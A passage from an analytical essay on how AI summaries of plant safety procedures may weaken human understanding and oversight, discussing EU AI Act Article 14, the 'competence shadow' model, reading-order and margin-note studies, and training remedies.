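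The experiments apply better to people who are new to a procedure, such as new staff, contractors, or planners preparing an unusual job. Like the participants, they have no earlier knowledge to fill the gaps in a summary. Even experienced staff are in the same position with procedures they rarely use, which may include some that matter most in an emergency. If the loss resembles the one in the ACT experiment, it would be modest for a single document. But a new employee may read hundreds of summaries in place of procedures before taking charge of a shift, and no experiment has followed people long enough to show whether such losses add up.

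Volunteers who earn the same whatever they learn also have little reason to read carefully, so they may lean on a summary more than an operator whose own safety depends on the answer. Hedrih notes that Melumad and Yun got the same results with topics that mattered personally to the participants, but interest in a topic is a much weaker reason to read carefully than the risk of being injured by a pump.

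A trial that settled the question would give trained staff either a full procedure or an accurate AI summary, wait some weeks, and then present situations in which the stated conditions are met but the procedure does not fit. Participants would get no warning that something is wrong, because the trial tests whether they notice. It would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' reading trial (d = 0.42). Studies of control-room crews, with between five and 14 crews at a time, would probably miss an effect of that size. A written or tabletop version could reach enough people but would show less about how they behave in a real plant.

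## Keeping judgement when overseers work from summaries

If summaries reduce people's understanding somewhat, a plant might still protect its oversight by changing how people use the summaries. How much protection it needs depends on what its overseers have to know, and European Union law sets one standard for that.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as "high-risk". According to the text published by the law firm activeMind.legal, a company that supplies such a system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations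 for their decisions, as a procedure assistant does.

Article 14 requires overseers to understand the AI system, but not the assumptions behind a pump procedure. A separate article requires companies that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. That could include knowledge of the procedure, but the article does not say so explicitly.

Awareness of automation bias has limited value. A supervisor who knows that people trust software too easily could read the five-line pump summary suspiciously, find that every line matches the source, and approve it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, identifies problems in enforcing the awareness duty and argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An understaffed night shift might be one such cause, and the supplier can't change it.

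Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and moved the start date. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

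Most procedure assistants would probably not count as high-risk. The most likely reason for one to count is that it is a "safety component", which the amended Act defines as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The definition excludes tools used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarizes draft guidelines that the European Commission issued before the amendment. Under those guidelines, a system used in critical infrastructure has to protect the installation directly to qualify, and tools that only provide information do not.

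The opposite reading is based on the consequences of failure. SRD Rechtsanwälte, a German law firm, points out that a system with no safety purpose still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety. An assistant that left out the exception for acid could cause an injury. But its supplier could reply that omitting a line is not a failure, since summaries are meant to leave things out, and that the answer could affect the pump only through a worker's actions.

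In the EU, companies must already take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who use assistants, whatever the assistants' risk. Until the July amendment, companies had to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level.

### Checking what one has not read

A reviewer can check a summary's lines fairly easily by comparing them with the cited passages. Omissions are harder to find because they have no citations. To find them, the reviewer has to read the whole procedure, which uses up the time the assistant saved, or already know what it contains. Someone who has cleaned the strainer for years will ask whether pump B is running even if the summary leaves that check out, but someone who has only seen summaries of the job has no reason to ask.

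Checking a summary requires some of the knowledge that people may lose by relying on summaries. A plant that introduces an AI assistant today has reviewers who learned from the full procedures, so its checks may work well for years and then weaken as those reviewers retire.

In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a review of trust research for Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) warn that users of a chatbot at a nuclear plant may reach wrong conclusions if they do not recognise its errors. They expect that a background in reactor operations may affect how people understand the chatbot's answers, and that staff who know plants well may foresee risks when an answer contradicts their expectations. Only five of the 41 papers they found dealt with operator skill, and they report that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear work affect trust in language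 models. Expertise may not make people suspicious. In one meta-analysis they cite, competence with AI and expertise in the task both predicted trust in the AI.

Better assistants would make up for some of the lost skill. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant omits an important condition from 10% of its answers, and that an experienced reviewer catches 80% of these omissions while a new one catches 10%. The experienced reviewer then approves a faulty answer in 2% of cases and the new one in 9%. If a better assistant omits a condition from only 2% of its answers, the new reviewer approves a faulty answer in 1.8% of cases, slightly fewer than the experienced reviewer did with the older assistant. This example covers only checking answers for omissions, and the new reviewer would still be worse at noticing when a complete and correct answer does not suit the job.

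### The competence shadow

Reviewers who do know the subject may still do worse if they see the AI's version first. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this for hazard analysis, the search for ways in which a system could hurt people. The paper's running example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking by what the AI has already produced, so that some hazards never occur to them. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative size:

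- **Framing.** The engineer thinks in the AI's categories, which leaves about 80% of the possible failures within reach.
- **Attention.** The engineer spends about 70% of the effort checking the AI's list, which leaves 30% for finding what it missed.
- **Confidence.** The engineer doubts any hazard the AI did not list, and keeps about 70% of them.
- **Time.** Managers see the AI produce a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24, which leaves 60%.

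Siddique multiplies these effects (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) to get about 0.10. The engineer is then about a tenth as likely to find each hazard the AI missed as when working alone.

The model compares four ways of dividing the work. In the example, an engineer working alone finds 85 of 100 hazards, and the AI alone finds 65.

| Arrangement | How it works | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI writes the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68 |
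| Human first | An engineer writes the analysis, the AI looks for gaps, and the engineer decides which additions to keep | 90 |
| Separate work | Three engineers and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead engineer combines them | 88 |
| AI for routine tasks | Engineers do the analysis, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84 |

In the formulas for the first two rows, h is the share of hazards the engineer finds alone, a is the share the AI finds alone, s is the combined shadow (0.10), and r is the share of the AI's possible additions that reach the final analysis.

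- AI first: a + (1 − a) × s × h
- Human first: h + (1 − h) × r × a

When the AI goes first, it finds 65 hazards. The engineer then finds three of the other 35, but would have found about 30 of them working alone. When the engineer goes first, they miss 15 hazards, and the AI could find about ten of these. Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's analysis makes the AI 30% less likely to find something new, and that the engineer accepts 70% of what it does find. This makes r 0.49, so the AI finds and the engineer accepts about five of the ten.

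The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Siddique says that the parameters are "not empirically measured" in safety engineering, though they draw on research into automation bias. Without any shadow, the engineer and the AI would together find 95 hazards. The shadow reduces this by 27, and 17 of those losses come from the attention figure, which is an estimate.

The human-first formula also leaves out time pressure, although Siddique's definition of human-first work includes it. If the engineer working first also loses 40% of the time and finds 51 hazards instead of 85, human first yields 67, about the same as AI first. With full time for both arrangements, human first yields 90 and AI first yields 70. Putting the human first therefore helps only to the extent that managers give the engineer enough time.

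A better AI would also narrow the gap. If it found 90 of 100 hazards alone, the AI-first order would find 91 and the human-first order 92. Siddique states that the AI-first order matches an engineer working alone once the AI finds 74 of 100 hazards, but the paper's own formula puts that threshold at 84.

Applying the model to procedure summaries is an inference. A supervisor who starts from a summary might think only of the conditions it mentions, spend the available time checking its lines, and doubt a half-remembered condition it omits. But the supervisor can resolve that doubt by checking the procedure, while an engineer doing a hazard analysis has no correct answer to check against. Lost confidence should therefore matter less for summaries than framing and attention do. The model also covers only the quality of one piece of work, not what the engineer learns from doing it.

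### Reading first and asking afterwards

The best direct evidence for reading a text before asking AI about it comes from a classroom study. In *The Effects of Immediate Versus Delayed Timing of AI Support*, Al-khresheh, Demirkol Orak and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 90 students of English at a Turkish university into three groups of 30. For ten weeks, the groups read passages in two 50-minute sessions a week. One group could ask ChatGPT for explanations and summaries while reading, another could do so only after reading the passage alone, and the third had no AI. Everyone took a ten-question test before and after the ten weeks, on different passages.

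| When students could use ChatGPT | Score before (out of 10) | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| After reading | 7.21 | 8.43 |
| While reading | 7.19 | 7.51 |
| Never | 7.08 | 6.32 |

The students who waited scored about 0.9 points higher than those who could ask ChatGPT at once, a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Unexpectedly, the group without AI did worse after 20 sessions than before them, perhaps because the second passage was harder or the students had lost interest. Either problem matters less for the comparison between the two groups that had ChatGPT. Al-khresheh and colleagues did not record what students asked or measure their effort, so it is unclear why those who waited scored higher. They may have known better what to ask because they had already struggled with the passage.

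The delay added no time in this trial because all groups had the same time limits, but it would at a plant. At two minutes a page, reading a 40-page procedure before its summary takes 80 minutes, which is nearly all the time the summary was meant to save. A quicker rule would have staff read only the scope, precautions and prerequisites before asking for the summary, which would take six minutes if these fill three pages. That reading would leave out exceptions inside the steps, such as the one for acid.

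### Notes beside the full text

Another approach leaves the procedure on the screen and puts the AI's comments next to it. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, tested such notes in three experiments with people recruited online. Participants read texts of about 500 words with help from a language model. Two hours later, they answered six questions on each text in 60 seconds, without the text.

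In the first experiment, 26 people used both a separate chat window and notes attached to passages they selected. Most preferred the notes, but comprehension did not differ significantly. In the second, 30 people either pressed a button that placed three summary notes in the text or chose which passages to summarize. Choosing took 39 seconds longer and made people feel much more responsible for the notes, but comprehension again did not differ significantly. The third compared six kinds of note, from a summary written entirely by the AI to a comment written without it, and found no measurable effect on comprehension.

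So there is no sign that AI notes harm readers who also have the full text. This fits the college-test experiment, in which scores fell when a summary replaced the passage but not when a tool accompanied it. But the samples were small, the texts were easy, and the tests measured how well readers understood the text, not whether they could tell if a rule applied to a new case. Joshi and Vogel also describe a study by Kreijkes and others in which high-school students took a test three days after reading. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who only asked the chatbot questions, although students preferred just asking.

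In the second experiment, the software's notes tended to fall near the beginning of the text when it chose the passages, whereas people spread theirs throughout. A worker who reads only the passages with notes in a safety procedure could therefore miss an exception in a late step. One participant thought that getting all the summaries at once would encourage people not to read the document. Notes also save little reading time, since their benefit depends on people reading the text beside them.

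### Summaries that have to state their conditions

A plant could require every summary to include the procedure's conditions, exceptions and reasons in fixed places. For the pump, this would add three lines:

- Use only if pump B is running.
- Do not open the drain if the pump has carried acid since its last rinse. Use the acid procedure.
- Check both the gauge and the drain, because sediment can block narrow pipes.

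These take perhaps 15 seconds to read, and they address all four situations from the earlier comparison, though a reader still has to connect the sediment with a dry drain. The experts have more work to do, because they have to confirm that the lists are complete. The tests of omissions measured what models write, so they can't show whether readers of such a summary would make better judgements.

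Stating a condition may not be enough. In the 1994 simulator study, half the crews at one plant read a caution aloud and then did not use it when it mattered. An assistant could, for example, ask whether pump B is running and show the steps only after the worker answers. Siddique cites research by Buçinca and others in which design features that make people think before accepting an AI's advice significantly reduced over-reliance on it. Such a question takes a few seconds per job, but after enough repetitions workers may answer yes without looking at the pump, much as some pilots did with their checklists.

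### Training on cases that do not fit

Training could supply understanding that people no longer get from reading. In *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, a report for the NRC, Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994) studied what such training would need for severe accidents, in which the reactor core overheats beyond what the plant's designers planned for and the written guidance may be less exact. They wrote that nuclear training had traditionally focused on mastering procedures, but that crews used judgement and reasoning even when they had procedures to follow.

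They divided the work into six processes: noticing data, interpreting the state of the plant, working out what will happen next, planning, acting, and using the results to update one's understanding. They then reviewed 19 training techniques and identified five features of effective ones:

- a model of how an expert performs the task;
- trainees who judge their own or others' performance against that model;
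- active practice on the task itself;
- support that lets trainees work up to the complete task;
- help with managing mental workload.

In one possible exercise for people who use summaries, a trainee receives an accurate summary and a description of a job, such as the pump with the dry drain, and says whether the procedure fits and why. The trainee then compares this reasoning with an experienced mechanic's. Some jobs should be ordinary ones where the procedure fits, because trainees who expect a trick every time may learn to depart from rules too readily.

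A plant could use the same exercise to test whether the skill is declining, by quietly placing faulty summaries among those its reviewers check and counting how many they catch.

The evidence that such training works is limited. Mumaw and colleagues reviewed existing techniques but did not test a programme on operators. In the small Airbus trial, training alone did not produce the behaviour the researchers wanted. Training also takes staff away from their work, and time on a full simulator is scarce, although pump exercises need only a table and some photographs.

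AI might make the exercises easier to prepare. Under the agreement between Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, instructors will be able to write simulator scenarios in ordinary language, create quizzes that adapt to each trainee and generate explanations of a plant's physics, according to Halldale. An instructor could then ask for ten versions of an emergency. In each one, the usual procedure would stop fitting the situation at a different point. The companies announced the agreement in October 2026 and have not reported any results.

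After each exercise, the same software will summarize how the trainees performed. An instructor who reads only that summary may miss the moment when a crew nearly noticed the problem, so the instructors' own judgement could weaken in the same way.

### When nobody opens the full procedure

These remedies assume that people would otherwise read the full text. A defender of AI summaries can reply that many people don't, and that reading a summary is better than reading nothing.

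How often this happens is uncertain. The field studies show people reading selectively, as the pilots did with their checklists, but do not measure how often procedures go unopened. The time Diablo Canyon's staff spent looking for documents suggests that some people give up before they find the right one.

The reply can be right on average and still leave out a danger. Suppose workers open the full procedure on half their jobs and take in 80% of its conditions when they do. After the plant introduces an assistant, they open the full text on only 10% of jobs. On the rest they read a summary that includes six of the procedure's ten conditions, and they take in 90% of those six. The table gives the chance that a worker knows a given condition when starting a job.

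| Condition | Before the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One the summary keeps | 40% | 89% |
| One the summary drops | 40% | 8% |
| Average of all ten | 40% | 57% |

Workers in this invented example know more than before, but hardly anyone knows the conditions that the summary leaves out. If those are the unusual exceptions, the plant will have fewer everyday mistakes, which may hide its greater exposure to rare ones. A summary that kept all ten conditions would raise knowledge of each to 89%, which is the strongest argument for requiring summaries to state them all.

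A worker who has not opened the procedure also knows they have not read it, and may ask a colleague. Someone who has read a fluent summary may be overconfident, like the students who used only ChatGPT in the Chinese vocational trial, and feel no need to ask.

The reply probably holds best for routine jobs, where experienced workers already skip the text and a short reminder can only help. It is weaker for rare jobs and new staff, because that is when people are now most likely to open the full procedure. Before introducing an assistant, a plant could check this by recording for a few months which procedures its staff open and for how long.
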